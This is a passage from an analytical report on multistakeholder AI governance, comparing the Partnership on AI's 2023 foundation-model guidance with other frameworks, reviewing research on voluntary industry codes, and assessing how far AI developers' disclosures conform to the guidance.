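Some of the same people worked on several of these documents, so the documents are not separate samples of what companies, academics and governments think. Anthony Barrett, the Berkeley profile's first author, and Markus Anderljung, who later became a vice-chair for the EU safety chapter, were both in the Partnership's working group. OpenAI co-wrote the 2022 statement, three other companies endorsed it, and all four had employees in the working group.

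The wording overlaps as well. In 2022 the three companies recommended "minimizing potential sources of bias in training corpora" and "techniques to minimize unsafe behavior". Under the Partnership on AI's checklist for frontier models with restricted access, a provider should "minimize potential sources of bias in training corpora", and the phrase about unsafe behavior differs from the companies' version only by the added word "model". The match is too close to be a coincidence, so somebody probably copied the companies' sentence or both texts had a common source. There is nothing improper about reusing sensible advice, but at least one baseline practice in the multistakeholder guidance closely follows words that companies had agreed among themselves.

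The checklist also refers readers to other groups for technical help. It recommends a draft of the Berkeley profile for security testing, and it refers to the Frontier Model Forum for several topics, including outside evaluation. The reference for outside evaluation is odd because the Forum is an association of companies. It may be a mistake, since the note under that heading mentions only "internal model evaluations".

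Companies also have some influence over the EU code's standards. The code defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models, so if those providers all tested for a risk badly, their method could still count as best practice. The code partly guards against this by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

### How much authorship explains

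It is fairly safe to conclude from the texts that the 2023 guidance covers more of AI's effects on workers and society than the other documents do, at least in their main requirements, and that the EU safety chapter is the most precise. It is much harder to conclude that mixed authorship caused the breadth or that public authority caused the precision.

The dates alone could explain much of the difference. The companies wrote their statement before ChatGPT existed, and the EU's experts finished three years later, when they could draw on far more research and earlier guidance, including the Partnership's. The documents also had different purposes. The EU chapter had to show companies how to comply with particular articles of a law, so the experts needed to set deadlines and had little reason to discuss annotators' wages. The Partnership was free to include whatever its participants thought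 important.

The fairest comparison is between the 2023 guidance and the first version of the Berkeley profile, which was out by December 2023. Both were voluntary and meant for developers of foundation models, and Barrett worked on both. But company employees helped draft the 2023 guidance, while university-affiliated researchers wrote the Berkeley profile after hearing from companies and others.

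The Berkeley text was firmer than the Partnership's guidance about when to stop development or deployment. Barrett and colleagues included thresholds for unacceptable risk among their minimum practices, and wanted developers to apply them before each major stage of investment or deployment. They also wanted governments to make such standards mandatory. The Partnership's baseline also covered when not to release a model, but its safety case for development was only a recommended practice. The Partnership was more demanding on pay and the disclosure of job losses.

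This is roughly what one would expect if giving companies seats weakened the rules that could halt a product, and a wider membership brought in more subjects. But this is only one pair of documents, and the Berkeley text may be firmer because it adapted NIST's framework, which already said that development should stop when catastrophic risks are present. The Partnership's drafters could have borrowed the same sentence, though they may never have considered it.

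## Research on whether mixed authorship changes documents and conduct

More systematic evidence comes from studies that compare large numbers of AI documents or measure whether companies in older industries changed their behavior after a voluntary code appeared. None of the studies below covers the 2023 guidance, but they test some common hopes and fears about mixed authorship.

### How outsiders might make a difference

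The simplest argument for mixed authorship is that it brings in more information. An engineer at an AI company knows how the company trains its models, while a labour researcher knows how the people who label the data are treated. A text they write together should cover more than either would alone. Information can also spread after publication. King and Lenox (2000) noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that meetings about an industry code give weaker firms a chance to learn from better ones.

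Bargaining can have the opposite effect, because a text that needs consensus may settle at whatever the most reluctant member will tolerate.

A company can also gain legitimacy from its co-authors. A human rights group's name on a document suggests to customers and officials that someone without a commercial stake has examined it. That is fair if the company follows the document, but if nobody can see what the company does, the name protects careless firms as well as careful ones. King and Lenox described a similar "smoke screen" effect with industry codes, which make firms look alike to outsiders.

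Capture tends to be slower. A body that set out to restrain companies comes to serve them, perhaps because they fund it, or because only they can afford to send someone to every meeting.

Sanctions can work no matter who wrote the rules, because a company that could lose a contract or a certificate has a reason to follow even a rule it dislikes.

### Wider participation and the content of AI documents

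*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), mentioned earlier, is among the largest comparisons of sectors. It covers 112 AI ethics documents that organisations in 25 countries published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 54 of them, private organisations (mostly companies) 26, and NGOs (including universities and professional associations) 32.

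Two people read each document and scored it on 25 ethical topics. A topic scored zero if it was absent, one for a passing mention and two for a substantive discussion.

| Average or share | Governments | Private sector | NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Score per topic, out of 2 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Documents that discuss a law in detail | More than half | One in five | One in three |
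| Length in pages | 39 | 14 | 46 |

About three-quarters of the private-sector documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group. About three-quarters of the government documents involved more people, and half had a highly participatory process, such as a series of workshops or a public comment period. Documents with less participation also tended to cover fewer topics, and in less depth.

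This fits the idea that more participants bring more information, but it is only a correlation, and an organisation with broad interests may both consult widely and write about many subjects. Length also matters, because a 14-page document has less room for 25 topics than a 46-page one. When Schiff and colleagues counted only the topics a document mentioned, the three sectors' depth scores were fairly close, at about 1.5 to 1.6. Companies differed mainly in discussing fewer subjects, and there is less evidence that they treated those subjects superficially.

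A bigger problem here is that the study has no category for mixed authorship. Schiff and colleagues assigned a document with several authors to the sector of the first organisation named. Under their rules, the 2023 guidance would probably count as an NGO document with a participatory process, even though company employees helped write it. The study is therefore better evidence about open drafting than about companies and outsiders writing a document together.

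The collection does help interpret two features of the 2023 guidance. Private-sector documents concentrated on problems that seem to have technical fixes, such as bias, and gave unemployment much less attention than government documents did. The Partnership on AI's guideline on severe labour-market risks is therefore unusual compared with company documents, which is some further evidence of outside influence. Existential threats and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) were among the least-covered topics in the collection, so the absence of loss of control from the Partnership's risk map may reflect a habit of the field more than pressure from companies. However, the collection ends four years before the guidance.

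Schiff and colleagues also warned about "participation-washing", in which organisers consult people for the sake of appearances. Their scores couldn't detect it, because the scores relied on each document's own account of how it was written. The scores also couldn't compare plans for enforcement. The researchers considered recording whether each document proposed any monitoring, but found that the overwhelming majority did not.

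Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University, built a database of AI "soft law", meaning programmes that set substantive expectations but that governments can't directly enforce. The 2023 guidance fits that definition but came too late to be included. According to the ASU College of Law, the database contains 634 programmes from 64 countries and regions, classified by up to 107 variables and themes. Tech Monitor reported that about 90% of them dated from 2017 to 2019, so most had little time to show results before the data ended.

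Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, identified dependence on aligned incentives as soft law's most cited weakness. An organisation creates the means of enforcement only once it is convinced that enforcement is in its own interest. This problem affects any voluntary text, whoever wrote it. A catalogue of programmes can show which ones provide for enforcement, but finding out whether enforcement works requires measuring conduct.

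### Responsible Care, an industry code without penalties

The American chemical industry is a good place to measure conduct because factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. Researchers can compare those reports with the goals of a voluntary code.

The chemical industry's trade association created its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling for years, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the code's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for pollution and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

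Like Responsible Care, the 2023 guidance mostly specifies practices rather than results and has no outside check. The main difference is that companies wrote Responsible Care without outsiders.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members in 1990. After that, members improved more slowly than non-members.

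The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is not very informative. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the code had made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

Meanwhile, toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could have pointed to a large, real reduction at its own plants without showing that Responsible Care had caused any of it.

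### Which firms join

Members of a code are hard to compare with non-members because firms choose whether to join. If careful firms join first, a useless code will look effective because its members were already doing well, while a useful code may look ineffective if firms in trouble join to get help or deflect criticism. King and Lenox found signs of the second pattern, so their results might have understated the effect of Responsible Care.

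Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant studied. For example, local political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant became cleaner when such pressure led Dow to join, the programme would be a likely cause.

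Gamper-Rabindran and Finger confirmed that firms with more difficulty reducing pollution tended to join. But even after correcting for this, they found that members' plants had not reduced their pollution relative to comparable plants elsewhere. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to non-members, enough to cancel out roughly a year of the industry's normal improvement. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another plant of the same firm. They tested that assumption, but it is debatable.

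From 2005, Responsible Care required third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and reports no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect.

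Audits alone are evidently not a reliable fix, possibly because an auditor can only enforce what a code requires. Responsible Care's original pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" without setting an amount, so a plant could comply and still pollute heavily. Anyone auditing compliance with the 2023 guidance would face the same problem wherever the guidance lets the provider set a threshold.

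### Mixed bodies have failed too

Responsible Care's results don't show that outsiders would have improved it. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is more relevant to that question. It reviews 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights. Over ten years, MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules. It concluded that such initiatives are useful for learning and building trust but "have failed" as institutions for protecting rights or holding companies accountable.

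Nearly all the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body included both industry and civil society. Only 13% included affected people, such as farm workers, and none gave them a majority. MSI Integrity argued that civil-society groups were poor substitutes for affected people, because they had less money and staff than companies and generally needed companies' votes to change anything. Slow procedures also favoured those satisfied with the existing rules. This is evidence for both bargaining down and capture, although it comes more from interviews and institutional rules than from records of particular negotiations.

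The standards were often weak. Of eight prominent initiatives covering supply chains, more than half mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage within a fixed time. MSI Integrity also criticised initiatives for using ambiguous language and making key standards optional. The 2023 guidance has both faults, though it does better than most of the eight on wages.

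Monitoring was no better. Most of the initiatives didn't require unannounced audits. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 published the names of those they had suspended or expelled. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

MSI Integrity's notes for journalists give a clear example of the danger of borrowed legitimacy. Social Accountability International, one of the 40, certified a garment factory in Pakistan as safe three weeks before a fire there killed nearly 300 workers.

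MSI Integrity didn't compare mixed bodies with industry-only ones, so its review can't show which kind does better. It also judged the initiatives by a demanding standard, and it described the outside research on agriculture and forestry initiatives as "mixed and inconclusive". The review is good evidence that mixed authorship doesn't guarantee protection, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference.

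### Where rules with consequences changed conduct

The most encouraging results concern the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), another of the 40 initiatives, which certifies logging companies. A certificate lasts five years, with yearly outside audits. Among other things, companies must close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers to stop illegal hunting.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, tested whether certification helped wildlife in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired seven certified logging areas with seven similar uncertified ones nearby and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs from cameras at 474 points. Mammals appeared 1.5 times as often in the certified areas, and forest elephants 2.5 times as often. Mammals under 10 kg, which hunters target less, showed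 no difference, and signs of hunting were rarer in the certified areas. This suggests that control of hunting explains much of the result.

But Zwerts and colleagues had no photographs from before certification, so the companies that sought it may already have managed their forests well. One certified company also refused access.

Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, dealt with selection more directly by comparing changes over time around certified logging areas in Kalimantan with those around similar uncertified ones. This removes differences that existed from the start. Between 2000 and 2008, certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. It had no significant effect on fires and increased the area of small gaps in the forest.

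*Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) summarised earlier research on the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a mixed body that also uses outside audits. That research found that certification had reduced deforestation, but mainly on plantations with little forest left, and that clearing elsewhere had offset the gains.

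Stigler and colleagues studied pledges by companies not to produce or buy palm oil from newly cleared land. Before 2013, plantations linked to mill owners with and without a pledge were both losing 7.1% of their forest a year to palm oil. By 2018–2020, the rate had fallen to about 0.5% for owners with a pledge and 0.6% for those without one. Stigler and colleagues attributed the fall to economic conditions and government policy. The companies that adopted pledges had conformed to them, but the forest would probably have fared about the same without the pledges.

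*Multinational enforcement of labor law* describes an experiment in Bangladesh that avoided the selection problem. A researcher worked with international clothing companies that bought from 84 factories. In 41 of the factories, selected at random, the companies enforced a legal requirement to have a safety committee of workers and managers. Compliance with the law improved in those factories, as did indicators of physical safety and awareness. A government had written the rule and powerful customers enforced it, so the rule didn't need a mixed group of authors to be effective.

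The evidence for sanctions is therefore stronger than the evidence for mixed authorship. The FSC combines the two, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The FSC's audits seem to have worked while Responsible Care's did not. This is only weak evidence that authorship matters, since logging and chemicals differ in many other ways.

### What carries over to a few large AI developers

There are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical firms, which should make cooperation easier. King and Lenox drew on an old economic argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to pay for it even if others don't contribute. A large AI company might accept expensive tests because one rival's disaster could bring strict regulation on every developer.

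Self-regulation has a hopeful precedent in the nuclear industry. King and Lenox cited research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American power plants. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the government's nuclear regulator could punish firms that ignored it. The 2023 guidance addressed a similarly small group, but its members competed intensely and mostly had no such regulator. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge its members. In AI, outsiders may find it harder to be informed than to be independent, because developers control access to their models and internal records.

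Unlike nearly all these schemes, the guidance also has no members, certificates or audits. A provider doesn't have to sign anything and can't be expelled. A careless company has no badge to display, which limits how much legitimacy it can gain from the guidance, but a company also has nothing to lose by ignoring the text.

Researchers will struggle to repeat the chemical studies for AI. Those studies compared thousands of plants, many of them outside the programme, using a public record of emissions. AI has only about ten leading developers, so a single unusual company could change the result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out that in concentrated industries, almost all firms tend to adopt a programme at once, which leaves few others to compare them with. Several leading AI developers helped write the 2023 guidance, and those that didn't, such as the Chinese ones, differ from them in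 many other ways. The worst possible harms are also rare, so a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the guidance had worked.

The cross-industry research gives some reason to expect wider participation to produce broader documents, but little reason to expect a voluntary document to change conduct when nobody checks the results and ignoring it has no consequences.

### The case for dialogue without measured results

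Bennett Freeman, who helped create or govern four of the initiatives that MSI Integrity reviewed, replied on the blog of the Harvard Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to dismiss them. Most of the companies and campaigners involved had never met before, and the initiatives gave them common standards where governments could not or would not act. Freeman regarded those standards as a first baseline for holding companies accountable, which law should reinforce when possible. Freeman also observed that it is particularly hard to demonstrate violations that didn't happen.

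The last point also applies to AI. Suppose an employee of a model provider learns at a workshop that contractors are punishing data workers for refusing disturbing tasks, and the company quietly changes its contracts. Those workers would be better off, but a study of published documents would miss the change, and the company might never mention it.

Still, almost any initiative could claim invisible benefits of this kind, and Freeman had an obvious interest in defending these. A small rights group that spends a year negotiating a voluntary text also has less time to campaign for a law. Access Now complained, among other things, that it had too little to show for its membership in the Partnership on AI.

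In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant offered a more pragmatic defence, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst way to govern AI apart from all the others. The argument is persuasive where the alternative is no rule at all, but less so where a voluntary text replaces a binding one.

MSI Integrity and Freeman agreed that such initiatives should supplement regulation, not replace it. They disagreed partly about the effect of flawed initiatives before regulation arrives. MSI Integrity feared that a weak initiative would persuade governments and consumers that someone was already dealing with the problem, while Freeman thought even an imperfect one gave later laws something to build on.

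## How far developers adopted the guidance

The Partnership on AI lists no companies that have agreed to follow the 2023 guidance, so the evidence of its uptake is indirect. Company staff praised the guidance when it came out, and several research groups have since scored what companies publish about their models. These sources show plenty of endorsement, but companies' practices match the guidance unevenly, and on some subjects less closely than in 2023. The sources contain very little evidence of adoption, in the sense of a provider changing its practices because of the guidance.

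### Endorsement without a signature

The Partnership on AI's October 2023 press release included eight messages of support. Joelle Pineau of Meta called the guidance "one of the most comprehensive, nuanced and inclusive frameworks" for building and releasing models openly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described it as "unique in its depth and scope". Francesca Rossi of IBM, Lama Nachman of Intel and Jerremy Holland of Apple mostly praised how the Partnership had consulted people. The other three came from the BBC, the ACLU and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of the eight came from an employee of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, although all three companies had staff in the working group.

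The messages don't commit any company to anything. Pineau came closest to discussing an employer's plans, by praising the Partnership's leadership "as companies like ours determine the best approach" to open and closed releases, but that wording is compatible with almost any approach Meta might have chosen.

No provider formally signed up to the guidance, because its website has no pledge or register and the Partnership on AI doesn't ask companies to report back.

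The Partnership had already tried a firmer arrangement with its Synthetic Media Framework, published in February 2023, which gives recommendations to organisations that make or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video. It has 18 named supporters, who submitted case studies of how they had applied it. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the Partnership's 2025 progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya, cites these case studies as an example of good documentation.

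A case study can describe a particular decision and how the recommendations affected it, which the messages of support don't do, although the company writes it and can choose a flattering example. Suppose a voice-cloning company writes that it had planned to release a tool without labels and added them after working through the framework. An outsider could check when the labels appeared and ask former employees about the plan. The Partnership's progress reports on the 2023 guidance don't trace individual decisions in this way.

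A provider could also cite the guidance in its own safety framework or in the system card for a new model. That would be stronger evidence of adoption than a quotation in the Partnership's press release, because the provider would be describing its own procedures. None of the reviews discussed below counted such citations. A count would be fairly easy, since most of these documents are public, but it would miss any company that borrowed a practice without giving credit.

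### The Partnership's 2025 progress report

Pratt and Tanjaya's report was the Partnership's first attempt to check what providers were doing. It covers the period after a model's release, when a provider can see how people use the model and what goes wrong. Pratt and Tanjaya built on the 2023 guidance with a working group from 18 organisations to define four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They divided these into 18 narrower processes.

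They then searched public documents from 12 providers and asked each provider to correct or add to the results. They assessed seven for open models (the Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI) and five for restricted ones (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI). They rated a process "low" if up to three providers carried it out or some did so partially, "medium" for four to six providers, and "high" for seven or more. The ratings are as of November 2024.

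| Rating | Number of processes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; systematic reporting of AI incidents to a third party |
| Low | 8 | Usage statistics by country or sector; reporting on labour and environmental effects; summaries of incidents |
| Medium | 4 | Monitoring for incidents and policy violations; disclosing researchers' access |
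| High | 2 | Committing money or staff to research on social effects; telling users how to send feedback |

(Pratt and Tanjaya did not rate the remaining process, user surveys, because providers may not be the main actors there.)

These ratings measure conformity with the guidance, although Pratt and Tanjaya call them levels of "adoption". A process counted even if the provider had it for reasons unrelated to the guidance. Pratt and Tanjaya attribute the better results largely to business incentives rather than to the guidance. They found significant progress only where companies had such an incentive, as when they collected feedback that they could use to train their models.

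The "medium" rating for monitoring understates adoption among providers of restricted models. Pratt and Tanjaya found that these providers generally monitor for abuse, while providers of open models often can't. If all five restricted providers monitored their models and no open provider did, the rating would still be "medium".

None of the 12 providers systematically reported AI incidents to a third party. This is harder to excuse, because the guidance makes notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents a baseline practice for frontier models with restricted access. Some providers may have told a regulator or a customer privately about a particular incident, and Pratt and Tanjaya point out that governments had not yet set up the structures to receive such reports. Companies already had a fairly uniform process for reporting software security flaws, which suggests that a shared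 system makes reporting easier.

Pratt and Tanjaya did not assess how well providers carried out each process, so a company could count as monitoring even if its filters caught hardly any abuse. Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond to requests for more information, so the report may understate what they do. The report also leaves out most of the 2023 guidance, including external testing before release, pre-systems cards and the pay of data workers.

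### The 2026 report and who produced it

Partnership on AI published the second report, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, on 29 April 2026. For it, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 providers and assessed them on 19 processes (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). They dropped BigCode and Inflection and added Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek, so the sample now includes two Chinese companies.

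This time they rated the "practice leaders" separately from the rest of the field.

| Practice | Progress by leaders, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support research on social effects | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

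The Partnership on AI rates the rest of the field "Limited" on usage information in one version of the table on its web page and "Moderate" in the other. "Limited" fits better with the accompanying finding that the rest of the field often lags in sharing information, but the page doesn't make clear which rating is correct.

These ratings measure how much progress providers had made, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ratings, which measure how many providers carried out a process. A company that published nothing about usage in 2024 and one good study in 2026 has made significant progress, but publishing such studies might still be rare.

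The written findings are more informative. The public now has more information about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, and some providers have warned of risks to entry-level workers. This is partly in line with the guideline on severe labour-market risks. But providers have not published research on the abuse of workers or on where their labour comes from. They report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. When they ask for feedback, they prioritise security flaws over broader safety problems.

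The Partnership is in an awkward position as an assessor because six of the 13 providers have had employees on its board, companies supply about half of its revenue, and it has an interest in showing that its own guidance has been useful. However, the 2025 report rated 11 of 17 processes "none" or "low", which counts against the suspicion that the Partnership went easy on its members.

The conflict of interest may have had more effect on how the Partnership presents its findings. Both reports give headline ratings for the field or for groups of providers, not for individual companies, though a spreadsheet with the evidence for the 2025 ratings is public. When the Partnership singles out companies, it tends to praise them. *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment*, its blog post about the 2025 findings, commended Anthropic for sharing data on how people use its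 Claude models at work, and Meta for research on the carbon footprint of AI. The post added that such examples "remain the exception and not the rule", but did not name a company that had done badly.

### Scores from outside the Partnership

Academic researchers have been more willing to name companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models, from where they get training data to how they enforce rules on use. An earlier edition, published in October 2023, the same month as the guidance, provides a rough baseline. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025.

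For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the rise therefore came from the researchers' own requests, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the guidance worked for a year and then stopped.

The fall in 2025 is also partly due to changes in method. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that they set a higher standard, which required disclosures to be useful. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI tied for last with 14 points. Six companies did not provide a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

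Comparing the same companies in both years removes the effect of the newcomers but not the effect of the stricter indicators. The companies below all lost points, and four of them had employees in the working group that drafted the 2023 guidance.

| Company | Change in score, 2024–2025 | Had staff in the working group |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | No |
| Anthropic | −5 | Yes |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
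| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

Changes to the indicators cannot explain all of the decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Helping to draft the guidance doesn't seem to predict openness. IBM, which had an employee in the working group, scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Meta and OpenAI also took part, but among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

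The Index is an imperfect test of conformity because it measures only disclosure. A provider that ran every evaluation in the guidance but published little about them would fall short on public reporting but still conform to many of the internal baseline practices. The Index also covers matters outside the guidance, such as a company's organisation chart.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked more narrowly at what providers report about seven social effects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the work of labelling data and moderating content. They scored 186 reports that providers published when releasing models. For each effect, a report received zero for no mention, one for a vague mention, two for a concrete result, and three for enough detail to understand the result properly. The reports averaged 0.72, while research by outsiders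 averaged 2.62.

The gap partly reflects what Reuel and colleagues compared. An academic who writes a paper about bias in a model will naturally describe the method, whereas a provider's release report covers many subjects. The trend among providers is more informative. Their average across all seven effects was 0.50 for models released in the third quarter of 2023, just before the guidance came out. Over the following two years, the quarterly averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, with no lasting improvement. The mix of companies changed from quarter to quarter, so small changes in the average mean little.

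Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company interviewee said evaluations of this kind often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another cited compliance and the wish to reduce risk. None of the reasons quoted was a voluntary code, though the interviews were few and not meant to be representative.

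Voluntary promises to a government have a somewhat better record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the 2023 commitments into 30 indicators and searched for public evidence that 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024, less than six months before the cutoff.

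Companies scored lowest on protecting unreleased model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The 2023 guidance also makes cybersecurity from the start of development a baseline practice for restricted frontier models. A zero means only that the researchers found no suitable public document. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how they did it, and some secrecy about security is sensible.

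The two sets of scores also show that a company's result depends heavily on the questions asked. OpenAI led the White House study but did poorly in the 2025 Index, while IBM led the Index but scored zero on weight security. A company could therefore cite whichever result made it look more responsible.

These studies are not fully independent. Kevin Klyman is an author of all three, and Rishi Bommasani is an author of two. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the Index scores were final. These facts give little reason to doubt the scores, but the studies share some assumptions about what counts as adequate disclosure.

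### A worked check: Google's Gemini 2.5

Industry averages can hide how well a single model conforms to the guidance. Google is a useful example because employees of Google and Google DeepMind helped draft the guidance, and Reuel and colleagues scored Google's releases from before and after October 2023. The newest Gemini model in their data is Gemini 2.5, from July 2025.

The table below assesses Gemini 2.5 as a frontier model with restricted access, which is the strictest reading. The practices come from the Partnership on AI's checklist for that combination, except for those in the last two rows, which come from the matching guidelines on the Partnership's website. The evidence is mainly the scores that Reuel and colleagues gave to Google's own reporting.

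| Baseline practice | Public evidence for Gemini 2.5 | Does it conform? |
|---|---|---|
| Report tests for fairness and harmful output, with methods and results | Vague mentions of bias and sensitive content; nothing on whether the model works equally well for different groups | Barely |
| Report other risk evaluations, such as those on privacy | Detailed reporting on privacy | Yes |
| Disclose potential environmental impacts | Nothing | No |
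| Pay data workers above the local living wage | Nothing on data or moderation labour | Unknown |
| Give users a clear channel for feedback | Google accepts feedback through the Gemini apps | Yes |

Developers failed most clearly on environmental disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary of the 2025 Index, lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among ten companies that disclosed nothing about their models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

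The lack of evidence on labour is not a breach, because the guidance's baseline is for the provider to pay the wage, not to publish it. Google could be conforming without anyone outside the company knowing. The fairness result also needs caution, since Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 thoroughly for bias and reported little. In an interview with Reuel and colleagues, an employee of an unnamed company said that bias is "something we downplay" because of the political climate. If that is common, published reports understate how much testing companies do. However, under the guidance the provider should disclose the results as well as run the tests, so withholding them would still fall short.

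Google's earlier releases make the picture worse. The table shows how much detail it reported, on the same scale from zero to three.

| Subject | PaLM 2, May 2023 | Gemini 1.0, Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.5, Mar 2024 | Gemini 2.0, Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.5, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitive content | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unequal performance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental costs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
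| Privacy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Financial costs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and moderation labour | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Google's PaLM 2 came out five months before the guidance and has the best scores in the table. Google employees helped write the guidance, but after its publication the company reported less on every subject except privacy.

Competition became much fiercer after 2023, and Google might have reported even less without the guidance, so the table doesn't rule out that the guidance had some effect. But if it did help preserve these disclosures, it preserved only a few.

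### Why conformity does not prove adoption

A provider that follows a baseline practice may be doing so for reasons other than the guidance. For example, Reuel and colleagues gave Meta's environmental reporting the top score for Llama 4, released in April 2025, which fits the guideline on environmental impacts. But they also gave it the top score for OPT, which Meta released in May 2022, 17 months before the guidance existed. Meta can't have started the practice because of the guidance, though the guidance could have given its staff an argument for continuing.

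The White House commitments, European law, business customers and competitors all gave providers similar reasons to act. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell such reasons apart even for commitments that companies had signed, and doing so is harder for guidance that nobody signed. They recommended that companies publish reports after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether it had changed what the companies did.

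Companies' existing practices may also have shaped the guidance. The company employees in the working group knew what their employers already did. If they proposed those practices for the baseline, their companies would have conformed from the day of publication, which would have appeared in a survey as successful adoption. The recommendation would still have some value, because it could spread a good practice to other companies, but evidence of that would have to come from providers that had no part in the drafting.

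Moonshot AI had no staff in the working group, but its handling of Kimi K3.1 Pro bears some resemblance to the guidance on staged release and safeguards. Moonshot justified its decisions about open weights by its own release principle, so this is at most partial conformity, with no sign that the company adopted the guidance.

The best evidence of adoption would be practices that are rare outside the guidance. If a company published a "pre-systems card" before starting work on a model, the idea would most likely have come from the Partnership. The studies above did not cover such cards, and a company could meet the baseline without publishing one, so a lack of public examples would not rule out adoption.

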